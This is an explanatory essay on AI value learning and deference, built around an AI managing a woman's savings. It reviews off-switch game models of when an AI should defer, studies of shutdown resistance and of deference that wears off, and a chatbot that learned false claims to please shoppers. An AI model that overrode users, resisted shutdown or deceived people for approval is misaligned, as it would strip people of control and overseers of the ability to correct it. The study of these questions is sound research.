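P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*A) ÷ (exp(*r*A) + exp(*r*B)).

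This is the noisy-choice formula for two options, with β set to 1. The developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. They can instead skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, using a method called direct preference optimization.

If seven out of ten annotators prefer response A to response B, the best-fitting scores for the two responses are 0.85 apart. The gap is the same whether the other three annotators were careless or wanted something different from an assistant, so the scores can't be used to tell error from disagreement.

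Annotators' judgements also don't directly measure welfare, or even the annotators' own preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers usually ask annotators how well a response meets a standard, such as following the instructions, rather than what they would like for themselves. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) adds that annotators judge quickly and in isolation from any later use of the response. An annotator might compare a reply congratulating the woman on her instruction with one setting out the tax charge, but will never learn how the workshop went.

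### What a person wants and how she errs

An obvious improvement is for the AI to learn how a person errs at the same time as it learns what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function, which is what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns what she wants into behaviour and contains all her good sense and all her biases. The AI sees only the behaviour. Two explanations of the woman's instruction would be:

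- She wants the workshop and does what best serves her wishes, so she sells.
- She wants to avoid the workshop and does what worst serves her wishes, so she sells.

If the same reversal runs through everything she does, both explanations fit her whole life equally well. Watching her for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows exactly what she would do in every situation. Any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour regardless. If the AI cannot narrow down the possible reward functions, then whatever it does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under one of them.

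Simplicity does not help choose between these explanations, though scientists usually use it to choose between theories that fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds only a few symbols, so the two explanations above are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are simpler still, such as that she wants nothing and just behaves as she does. A realistic account of human bias would be long, since it would have to include details such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is therefore more complex than the absurd ones, but this is a conjecture that they do not prove.

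People nevertheless constantly guess what others want and what mistakes they are making, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions, beliefs about which objectives are likely and what counts as sensible reasoning, that they could not have learned from observation alone. An AI needs some too. One is noisy rationality, which rules out the possibility that the woman always does what she wants least, but it is too strong because it treats bias as noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest *resource rationality*, the assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. With it, an AI can predict which errors people will make and give more weight to decisions they have thought about for longer. It would then learn little from the woman's eight years of not looking at her fund and a lot from a plan she has been considering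 since the spring. The AI could also assume that people mostly mean what they say. Otherwise, her explanation of why she wants the workshop is only more behaviour to interpret.

Value learning relies on assumptions, as all inference does, and can still be useful. But an AI that refuses to sell because the woman "really" wants security cannot have inferred this from her choices alone. The conclusion also depends partly on someone's decision about what counts as a mistake.

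### Whose wishes, and in what form

Designers also have to decide what the AI should serve once it has made its inferences. Gabriel distinguishes six targets.

| Target | The AI does | In the savings case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Sells everything now, including a holding with an exit fee that lapses on Friday |
| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | Sells in time for the lease, and checks whether the holding with the fee can wait until Friday |
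| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Sells or holds, depending on how it weighs this morning against eight years |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | Sells if it predicts that she would still want the workshop after learning how such workshops fare |
| Interest or well-being | What is best for her | Holds, unless directing her own life is worth more to her than the expected loss |
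| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that | Warns her and sells, if the shared norm is that competent adults control their own money |

Taking instructions literally is the mistake in the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. A person's intentions are a better guide than her literal instructions, but they can be misinformed or harmful. Revealed preferences give little guidance about situations a person rarely meets, and the woman has never opened a business. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment, though developers still rely on them heavily. To use informed preferences, the AI has to correct the preferences it observes, and even then the person might want something that harms her or somebody else.

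Gabriel is more favourable to well-being. He thinks people agree more about its core elements than about which goals are rational, and he suggests as a rough limit that AI should not act against human interests. But he does not think well-being can be the whole target, because a person can benefit from something she is not entitled to, as when she gains from theft. He prefers values as the target because they can combine a user's direction with fixed limits. His example is Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free unless they would harm somebody else. In the savings case, the AI sells under the harm principle. If the limit is instead that AI must not act against anyone's interests, and the AI expects the workshop to make the woman poorer and more worried, it may have to refuse. Gabriel also acknowledges that it is unclear which principles an AI should follow and who has the right to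 choose them.

Russell, who helped to found inverse reinforcement learning, later proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a safe AI should aim only to satisfy people's preferences, start out unsure what they are, and treat what people do as evidence about them. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) puts him among those who would align AI with human preferences, perhaps by inferring them from behaviour. In the savings case, such an assistant would take the instruction as strong evidence that the woman wants the workshop, and would ask her about it if asking were little trouble. Whether it then obeyed would depend on how sure it was of its own estimate of her preferences.

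More ambitiously, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI powerful enough to shape the whole world, so his proposal does not directly cover what to do about one person's savings account. It might imply a rule about how AIs should treat people's property, which might well be to let adults spend their own money.

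Extrapolation applied to the woman alone resembles the informed-preference target, except that it changes her character as well as her beliefs. Her extrapolated self may open the workshop tomorrow if she wishes she were braver, or wait a year if she wishes she were less impulsive. The AI would have to predict the decision of someone who does not exist, and a wrong prediction would be very hard to detect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is far from clear how to put principles as abstract as this proposal and Gabriel's appeal to values into practice.

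### Standards for an assistant

Their own criticism applies mainly to the targets that consist of preferences. A preference is only a ranking, without the person's reasons for it. Suppose the AI knows only that the woman ranks the workshop above her investments, and then the rent on the premises doubles. The AI should look for a cheaper business if she wanted to work for herself, but for a job in somebody else's shop if she wanted to repair bicycles. It can't tell which from the ranking, because she constructed the ranking from reasons that the AI never learned.

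A person may also have no settled ranking. Security and independence might be good in such different ways that she can't say which is better, but a reward function has to put both on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept such a scale for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. They think it unsuitable for an assistant that helps someone for years in all parts of her life, because rankings from one context may not apply in another and what she wants will change.

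They would instead align an AI with standards suited to its role, which everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on. They suggest that a good general-purpose assistant does not assume it knows what the user wants. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her make an informed one without pretending to know which option is best or trying to optimise her life. It takes account of the values behind her requests without manipulating them, and it may refuse to harm others. With the woman's savings, such an assistant would give its estimate, go through the figures with her if she wanted, and then sell. They also argue that training already works this way to some extent, because annotators judge responses by standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

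A preferentist can reply that these standards need a justification, and that informed preferences may provide it. If people have thought about the alternatives and still want assistants that leave hard choices to them, that is an informed preference. The standards would then be a sensible way to satisfy informed preferences when machines often misread particular people, much as a doctor's duty to get consent may serve patients better than her own guess about each of them. If informed people would not want a standard, it is hard to see why it should have authority over them. The preferentist can also accept much of the criticism about changing preferences. When someone changes her mind because she has learned something, the AI can aim at what she would want after learning it, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves describe as a partial solution.

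The reply works well when ignorance is the problem, as when the woman does not know about the tax charge. It works less well when her wants could develop in several directions and no fact makes one of them the better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach handles this case better, because their assistant can help without first deciding which future self is right. But their approach has a similar gap, because what it requires depends on the AI's role. Carrying out a reckless order may be proper for a stockbroker but improper for the trustee of a family fund. The standard therefore settles the woman's case only after somebody has decided which of these roles the AI has, and people who disagree about paternalism will disagree about that too.

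### Preferences that the AI changes

An AI that talks to someone every day can change what that person wants as well as learn it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order her some. If its training rewarded her eventual satisfaction, the assistant might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that is easier than helping her eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

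To study such cases, they extend the standard mathematical model of decision-making so that the person's reward function can change, including through the AI's actions. The AI's objective then has to specify *which* of the person's reward functions counts at each moment. In one of their examples, the AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores this at −100, but once it has made him a believer, he scores each further showing at +100. If each step counts as Bob judges it at the time, three showings add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

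Other objectives have different problems. If only the final Bob's judgement counts, the AI is rewarded for converting him, even when it plans only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues think the usual training of language models resembles this objective, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. If only the initial Bob's judgement counts and he already believes in conspiracies, the AI will try to keep him believing in them. Under this objective, the AI would hold the woman to the answer she once ticked on a questionnaire. Shortening the AI's planning horizon removes only some incentives to influence people, since clickbait is rewarded immediately. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards some influence the person may not want or makes the AI so cautious that it often does nothing.

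The most cautious test permits an AI's policy only if every version of the person that could result would like it at least as much as having the AI do nothing. In the conspiracy example, only inaction passes. In the savings case, the result depends on what "nothing" means. Carroll and colleagues mean that the system does not exist, in which case the woman would ring a human broker and sell. Blocking the sale would therefore fail the test, because her present self would rather have no AI than one that refuses. Showing her a month of carefully selected articles about bankrupt shops would also fail, even if she later became glad of them.

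These examples are deliberately simple, and they show what a perfect maximiser would do, not how often real systems do it. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve, and perhaps AI assistants can too.

### Learning from later outcomes

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a related effect when they trained chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them. The shopper then bought one or none. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest was $400 scored 0.8.

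Liang and colleagues trained a shopping chatbot on ratings given straight after each conversation. Satisfaction rose throughout training, but the score for how well shoppers fared fell below zero, which means that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned to please them with false claims, for example that two products had the 8K screen the customer needed when neither did. When the evaluator instead saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving feedback, satisfaction and the score rose together.

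This is good evidence that immediate approval can train an AI to make people's choices worse. Anyone going by the ratings would have thought the chatbot was improving. The evidence that training on hindsight fixes the problem is more limited. In the main experiments, a language model played both shopper and evaluator and also simulated the outcomes. However, Liang and colleagues report that people in an online study also did better with the chatbot trained on hindsight. Their measure of benefit works because a television either has the required screen or does not. It may take ten years to become clear whether the workshop was good for the woman, and hedonists and list theorists might still disagree. By then, she might also have adapted to a disappointing life and rate it highly.

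Immediate feedback from real users has the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model on users' binary reactions to a chatbot and tested the result in live use. Positive feedback rose significantly, but the method also gave the chatbot ways to game the reward. The paper suggests optimising in future for long-term measures such as retention, engagement and trust. Twitter's experience with engagement is a reason to be wary of the first two.

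Most other recent work on long-run welfare consists of proposals. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* recommends collecting people's judgements repeatedly as the results of using an AI's answers unfold. *Position* (2026) argues that labels from a single session reward agreement and reassurance even when discomfort or disagreement would be better for the person's well-being. It cites a widely reported case in which a late-night chat grew into days of continuous conversation while the user's sleep and eating deteriorated. One case can't show how common such episodes are or how much the labels contribute to them.

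Klingefjord and colleagues (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, want AI to learn people's values directly. They consider Gabriel's definition of values too vague to use, and define a value as a criterion that someone uses in choosing and does not treat merely as a means to something else. In their procedure, a language model asks people what they would attend to in a difficult case, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants then judge whether a person who moved from one value to another would have become wiser, and these judgements form a network called a moral graph. People who began with a slogan often ended with a more specific value, such as giving the girl a chance to consult mentors with more experience of life.

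*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) treats this as an early example of what it calls thick models of value, which record why something matters to a person and how it relates to the other things she cares about. The paper argues that repairing preferences, for instance by discarding choices made under misleading conditions, depends on norms that preferences do not contain. It proposes extending thick models from assistants to markets and regulators. In the savings case, such an assistant would ask the woman what she cares about in running a workshop and try not to replace that with a target such as maximum wealth.

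The moral graph was tested on a representative sample of Americans, and 89% agreed that the process and its outcome were fair even if their own value did not win. This is evidence that people would accept the procedure. It does not show that an AI trained on the graph would benefit them, and the procedure did not include the step from the graph to an AI's responses. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical" and list as an open question whether values elicited in this way can reliably guide an AI's behaviour.

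## When a welfare-maximising AI would defer to a choice

Suppose the AI's best judgement is that the woman should leave her money invested, and that it cares only about her welfare, giving no weight to her making the decision herself or to any right to make it. It might still send the cash, because her wanting it may be better evidence of what is good for her than anything else the AI has. Researchers who worry about AI systems that people cannot stop have worked out when such an AI would defer, and their mathematics applies to this case with little change.

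### Acting, asking and standing down

An AI with a fixed objective usually has a reason to keep people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot that has to fetch the coffee can't do so if it has been switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether this also holds for an AI that aims at a person's good but is unsure what that is.

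In their game, an AI considering an action has three options. It can *act* without consulting the person, *ask* by proposing the action and letting her approve or stop it, or *stand down* by dropping the action without asking her. The action is worth *U* to her, which may be negative, and dropping it is worth zero. She knows *U*, while the AI knows only how likely each possible value is.

If the person is rational, she approves the AI's proposed action when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad. So if the AI asks first, she gets every benefit she would have got if it had acted without asking, and she avoids the harm.

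Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through another of Russell's examples, in which an assistant called Rob must decide whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from the 40% chance that the booking would be bad for her, in which case she rejects it and avoids an average loss of 20.

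The more confident Rob is, the less it gains by asking. If the range runs from −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, asking is never worse than acting or standing down. Asking is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to the theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average.

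But a gain of 0.5 is easy to lose. Neth points out that the proof assumes the AI learns the person's preferences without error, when in practice it might mishear her. If Rob has a 2% chance of taking Alice's yes for a no, or her no for a yes, asking in the second example is worth only about 39.7, and Rob should book without asking. The theorem about free information also assumes that the AI maximises expected value and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly, which can take more computation than any real system has. An AI designed to be especially careful about worst cases might prefer not to hear evidence that could mislead it. Neth adds that nothing in the architecture of present AI models obviously corresponds to decision rules of this kind, so these results are about idealised agents. They also assume that asking has no downside, not even a delay.

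### When the person can be wrong

People are not perfectly rational, and some are far from rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They think the toddler should not have an off switch. The car can determine fairly well what it should do, and a toddler who pressed the switch would probably not be reporting a fault.

The woman is a competent adult, so her case is less clear. To see how much her errors matter, suppose staying invested is either 10 units better or 10 units worse for her than cashing out. The AI's confidence that staying is better, *q*, is 0.7. Her accuracy, *p*, is the probability that she picks the option that is better for her.

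If the AI acts on its own view, it keeps the money invested whatever she says, which is worth 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 10(2*q* − 1) = 4. If it stands down, it cashes out without asking, which is worth zero.

If the AI asks and complies, the money stays invested in two cases. With probability *qp*, staying is better and she correctly chooses it, which gains her 10. With probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*), cashing out is better but she mistakenly chooses to stay, which loses her 10. The expected value of asking is therefore 10(*p* + *q* − 1).

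| Her accuracy (*p*) | Acting | Asking and complying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 |

Asking her does better only if *p* is greater than *q*. This is the earlier comparison between a person's choice and another measure of her welfare, which here is the AI's own estimate. The AI would therefore override her even if it thought she was a good judge of her welfare, as long as it thought it was a better one.

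She has already told the AI to sell, but this does not change the result, because the AI should treat her instruction as evidence. If her accuracy is 0.8, the instruction lowers the probability that staying is better from 70% to 37%, and the AI should sell. If her accuracy is 0.6, the probability falls only to 61%, and the AI should keep the money invested.

The game leaves out another option, which is for the AI to ask her and then decide for itself. For a welfare-maximiser, this is never worse than promising to comply. When *p* is 0.8, the AI does what she says. When *p* is 0.6, it keeps the money invested whatever she says, just as it would have done without asking. So this AI never acts against its own final estimate, and it defers to her only when her instruction is strong enough evidence to change that estimate.

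The rule that *p* must exceed *q* assumes that the two mistakes are equally harmful and that she is equally good at avoiding both. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops these assumptions and shows that the AI's best option depends on five numbers: the probability that its proposed action is good for her, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and her accuracy in each case. Asking is better than acting if the losses she would prevent are larger than the gains she would mistakenly refuse.

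Suppose, for example, that staying invested would leave the woman 20 worse off if the workshop is right for her, because she would spend years regretting it. With *q* at 0.7 and *p* at 0.6, she would prevent an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.6 × 20 = 3.6 and refuse an expected gain of 0.7 × 0.4 × 10 = 2.8. The AI should therefore ask and comply, even though it trusts its own view more than hers. If the AI's error would be the less harmful one, the threshold moves the other way, and the AI may override someone even when *p* is higher than *q*.

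Wängberg and colleagues model a person who errs as a rational person who wants the opposite of what is good for her. In their game, she and the AI can conflict because they may disagree about what is good for her. This seems to describe the savings case fairly, since the AI thinks it is acting in the woman's interest and she has no reason to agree.

### Uncertainty against responsiveness

In the savings example, the woman is just as likely to err over a large loss as over a small one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly use the noisy-choice model instead, in which people err less when more is at stake. They assume that the AI's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Writing π(*U*) for the probability that the person approves an action worth *U*, they prove that

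Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

The incentive to ask, Δ, is how much better asking is than the best the AI could do without her. σ² measures how unsure the AI is. π′(*U*) is how quickly her probability of approving rises as the action gets better for her, and its average, E[π′(*U*)], measures her responsiveness to value. |μ| is the size of the AI's average estimate and shows how strongly the AI leans towards acting or standing down. *C* is the event that she corrects the AI by deciding against what it would have done alone. In words, the incentive to ask is the AI's uncertainty times her responsiveness, minus the strength of its leaning times the chance that she corrects it.

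The part after the minus sign is what the AI would expect to lose if her corrections were as random as lightning striking the off switch. The other part is what it gains because they are not random.

Suppose the AI thinks that staying invested is worth 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 9, which is close to the savings example. The woman judges the value of staying with some random error and approves if it looks positive to her. The results for two sizes of error are:

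| | Moderate error (standard deviation 12) | Large error (standard deviation 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Her average responsiveness | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| Uncertainty × responsiveness | 2.08 | 0.78 |
| Chance that she corrects the AI | 39% | 46% |
| Leaning × chance of correction | 1.58 | 1.84 |
| Incentive to ask | 0.50 | −1.06 |

When her errors are large, she corrects the AI slightly more often. But her corrections depend less on what is good for her, so the AI does better to ignore them.

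The formula also implies that if a person is, on average, less likely to approve an action the better it is for her, asking her is always worse than not asking, however uncertain the AI is. People may be like this about some subjects. Most of the employees in the health insurance study chose plans that cost more and gave them nothing extra in return, so a welfare-maximiser would have no reason to defer to their choice of deductible, though it might well defer to their choice of doctor.

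Later versions of the game show the same pattern. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), an AI has less incentive to defer if it believes the human is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) combines noisy choices with options that the person cannot compare. The woman may be unable to compare security and independence, and if so, a single number such as +10 misdescribes what is at stake.

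### An AI that is too sure of itself

The AI has to estimate *p* and *q*, and it can get either wrong. Suppose it is 90% confident that staying invested is better, when its evidence supports only 60%, and her accuracy is 0.7.

| | Acting | Asking and complying |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI expects (*q* = 0.9) | 8 | 6 |
| What she gets on average (*q* = 0.6) | 2 | 3 |

The AI acts because it expects to give her 8 units of welfare, but it gives her only 2. If it had asked, she would have got 3. Its only error is being too sure of its view, and its motives are entirely benevolent and its calculation is correct.

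Too little confidence also does harm. If the AI is 60% confident when it should be 90% confident, it asks, and she gets 6 instead of 8. In this example she loses more from that error than from overconfidence, so a welfare-maximiser cannot assume that doubting itself is harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident AI will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. In their simulations, the AI was most valuable to the person when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to ask but lowered its value to her, and the drop was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

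The AI learns more when it errs by asking too often than when it errs by overriding the woman without asking. Asking shows it that she disagrees and lets it see what she does instead. After an override, it may never learn that she disagreed, and it will not see how the workshop would have gone.

Estimating her accuracy is harder still, because the AI would need to know which of her past choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that it cannot learn this from her behaviour alone. Suppose it instead counts every disagreement with its own estimates as her error. Suppose also that the AI is right 60% of the time, she is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They are both right 42% of the time and both wrong 12% of the time, so they agree in 54% of cases. The AI would then put her accuracy at 0.54, even though she is the better judge. Overconfidence about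 *q* therefore leads it to underestimate *p* too, and both errors make it more likely to override her.

### Learning from orders

The off-switch game takes the AI's uncertainty about what a person wants as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines an AI that has to learn this from the person's orders. In each round of the model, she orders an action, and the AI either carries it out or does something else. Each action has features, such as its cost and how long it takes, and its value to her is a weighted sum of them. She knows the weights, but the AI has to estimate them from all her orders so far. It then takes the action that scores best under its estimate.

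"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible AI obeys every order if and only if the person giving the orders is rational. If she sometimes errs, the best AI sometimes disobeys her, and on average it gets her more of what she wants than an obedient one would. This is because an obedient AI can never do better than the order it receives, while an AI that remembers earlier orders can notice when the latest one does not fit them.

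Their simulations used ten actions and ten features, with the weights and features drawn at random. The person followed the noisy-choice model with β set to 2. As the AI learned her weights, it obeyed her less and less, until it obeyed only when she ordered the best action. With a more erratic person, the AI eventually gained more by disobeying, but this took longer because it learned less from her orders about what she wanted.

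These results hold when the AI's model includes everything the person cares about. Milli and colleagues also tested an AI whose model had too many or too few features. The AI with too many features was more obedient than it would have been with the correct model, but it still eventually learned to do as well as possible. When features were missing, the AI was less obedient than it should have been, and it could do worse for the person than if it had always obeyed.

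Missing features are dangerous because an AI of this kind obeys an order only if some weighting of the features in its model would make that order the best one. Suppose its model of the woman contains only income and peace of mind, and the AI assumes she wants more of both. It expects the workshop to give her less of each, so no weights could make selling the best choice. The AI will then treat her instruction as a mistake however often she repeats it, even if the real mistake is that its model omits her wish to work with her hands.

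Milli and colleagues suggest two ways to make this less likely. One is to have the AI adopt whichever weights make her orders most probable, ignoring what it expected beforehand. It is then at least as likely to obey her first order as any other AI that learns her weights from her orders. It also takes the same actions whatever value of β it assumes. The AI that earlier assumed the woman chose erratically kept her investments only because its initial confidence in security outweighed her instruction, so an AI that ignored that confidence would sell.

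The other suggestion is a test for missing features. The AI obeys the first ten orders and checks how often it would have chosen the ordered action itself after learning from that order alone. If its model is adequate, it should nearly always choose the same action. If it does so less often, the model is probably missing something, and the AI keeps obeying. In the simulations, an AI with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

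They conclude that AI systems should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make the systems err towards obedience. The argument is persuasive, since models of what people care about will leave things out for a long time. However, the simulated people make random errors, unlike the employees who chose dominated health plans. Extra features in an AI's model of what people care about make repeated mistakes like those employees' harder to detect, because the AI can explain more of them as tastes.

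### Deference that wears off

In these simulations the AI obeys less as it learns more, and some critics think the same would happen to any AI that defers only because it is uncertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. They want AI systems to be *corrigible*, which means letting people stop and correct them even when the systems' design is flawed. Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), hopes that uncertainty about human preferences can make AI systems corrigible.

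*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) sets out the objection and an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky about it. The AI defers because the person knows something about its objective that it does not, but it can learn this by observing her or asking her questions. Once it has learned everything it can, it learns nothing new from her permission and has no further reason to wait for it. An AI that foresees this also has a reason not to let people stop it now, since it expects to serve its objective better later if it keeps running.

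In the savings case, suppose the AI talks to the woman every day for a year and its confidence rises from 0.7 to 0.97, while her accuracy stays at 0.8. Acting is now worth 9.4, compared with 7.7 for asking and complying, so what she told the AI about herself has made it less willing to do as she says.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the AI's only source of information is the person's decision about the off switch. They acknowledge that an AI with other sources might have an incentive to avoid being stopped, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly concludes that deference depends on the AI's other sources of information and on how well calibrated it is.

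Someone who cares only about welfare may not see a problem here. If the AI is right 97% of the time, overriding her makes her better off on average. The objection matters to a welfarist only if the AI's settled view could be badly wrong, and Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether it could be.

Russell replies that the AI should begin with a broad range of possible objectives and narrow it gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission. It could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had ruled out the true one from the start. And if it settled on an objective only 0.1% different from the true one, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, which is probably much more than they would achieve unaided. Yudkowsky answers that the AI will stop asking well before it is certain, as soon as it expects no further evidence to be worth gathering. He also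 thinks that any learning rule people now know how to write would settle on something very far from what they value. According to the article, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

There is some reason to agree with Yudkowsky that an AI's errors could last. More data does not help an AI whose model lacks a relevant feature or misdescribes how people err, and an error of 0.1% seems an optimistic guess for something nobody knows how to measure. But his claim that the result would be very far from human values is also a prediction, and he gives little argument for it in the exchange. For example, an AI that manages people's savings and overlooks their love of manual work would do real harm without causing a catastrophe.

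### Replies from model error and private knowledge

A modest amount of doubt about its own model is not enough to make the AI defer. Suppose the AI would be 97% confident in its estimate if its model were sound, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has missed something so important that the estimate is no better than a coin toss. Its overall confidence falls to about 92%, which is still well above her accuracy of 80%. It would defer to her only if it put the chance of such a failure above 36%.

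Designers have more reason to worry about model error than the AI does, because they need not trust its confidence. They can look at cases in which AIs wanted to override people and try to find out who was right. If it was usually the people, and the stakes were similar either way, a general rule of complying would be better for welfare than letting each AI decide, however confident the AIs were. This seems to be the best welfarist case for erring towards obedience, and it weakens only if the AIs' record improves, not merely because they become more confident. But an AI whose sole aim is each person's welfare would have no reason of its own to follow the rule when it was sure that breaking it would help, so designers would have to give it something besides that aim to get it to comply.

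A different reply is that the woman may always know things that the AI doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study a version of the game in which the person and the AI each have some private information. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system. The AI has code for the job and knows which version the code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

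| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running code, the person does best to refuse when she has version 1.0 and approve when she has version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4. She then knows that any question is about new code, which could crash version 1.0, and she can prevent the crash by refusing when she has that version. So even when the person is perfectly rational and shares the AI's goal, the best AI sometimes acts without permission.

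The AI can always defer without loss to a person who knows everything it knows, but it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Her private knowledge therefore answers the objection only while the AI lacks it. The woman could share some of it by explaining herself, but probably not all. She may be unable to say what she dreads about Monday mornings, and next year she will know things about herself that she does not know today. As long as the AI has new things to learn from her, it has not fully updated. Still, its confidence can exceed her accuracy long before it knows everything she knows.

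Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asked when the person knew only the first digit of her version number. When she knew the whole number, the best AI ran one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rose from 1 to 4/3. How often an AI asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves someone.

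However, the result about a fully informed person gives a welfare-maximiser an alternative to overriding. If the AI can tell the woman everything it knows about small workshops, and she can use that information well, it can leave the decision to her without expecting her to be any worse off. She needs the evidence behind the AI's conclusion as well as the conclusion itself. If she has all the evidence and still reasons badly about it, private information is no longer the problem, and the AI must again compare *p* with *q*.

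## What choosing is worth to the chooser

Suppose the AI has told the woman everything it knows and listened to her reasons, and it still expects, correctly, that the workshop will leave her poorer and more worried. Her instruction is then no use as evidence about how the workshop will affect her finances or how much she will worry. Would she lose anything if the AI kept her savings where they are?

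### Why people want to decide

In *The Significance of Choice* (1986), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes several reasons to want an outcome to depend on one's own response. In a restaurant, he wants his dinner to depend on what he orders because he will then probably get food he likes. This is the *instrumental* value of choice, the only kind that comparing *p* with *q* measures. It disappears if he is drunk, or if his friends know the cuisine and he does not.

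Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would be more likely to get something she liked if she chose it. A present from him means more if it reflects his feelings about her and his memory of what she likes. He called this value of choosing *demonstrative*, and in later work *representative*. He wants to choose his own furniture for similar reasons, and feels even more strongly about choosing his career and where he works. Likewise, a workshop the woman chose would reflect her tastes and her nerve, but an investment plan the AI chose would not, however much it earned.

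Choice has *symbolic* value when adults normally make a decision for themselves unless they are incompetent, because taking that decision away from someone then implies that she is incompetent. Scanlon might order his own dinner, even if he would eat worse, to avoid showing his friends how little he knows about food. If the AI sends other customers their money on request but holds back one customer's, it treats her as less competent than they are. If it delays every large withdrawal by a week, she has much less to resent.

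People sometimes have reason not to want to make a decision themselves. Scanlon would rather not decide whether a friend or a stranger gets a job, because he does not want the result to look like his judgment of their merits. People also disagree about how much particular choices are worth. Some motorists think they lose something important under a seat-belt law, but Scanlon regards the loss as trivial.

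He thinks that restricting people for their own good is likely to seem justified when they risk a very serious loss, choose badly in the circumstances, and would lose little demonstrative value. The case is stronger if the mistake is so common that the law doesn't mark any particular group as inferior. A ban on dominated health plans would meet these conditions fairly well, but blocking the workshop would meet them poorly, because how to earn a living is one of the things people most want to decide for themselves.

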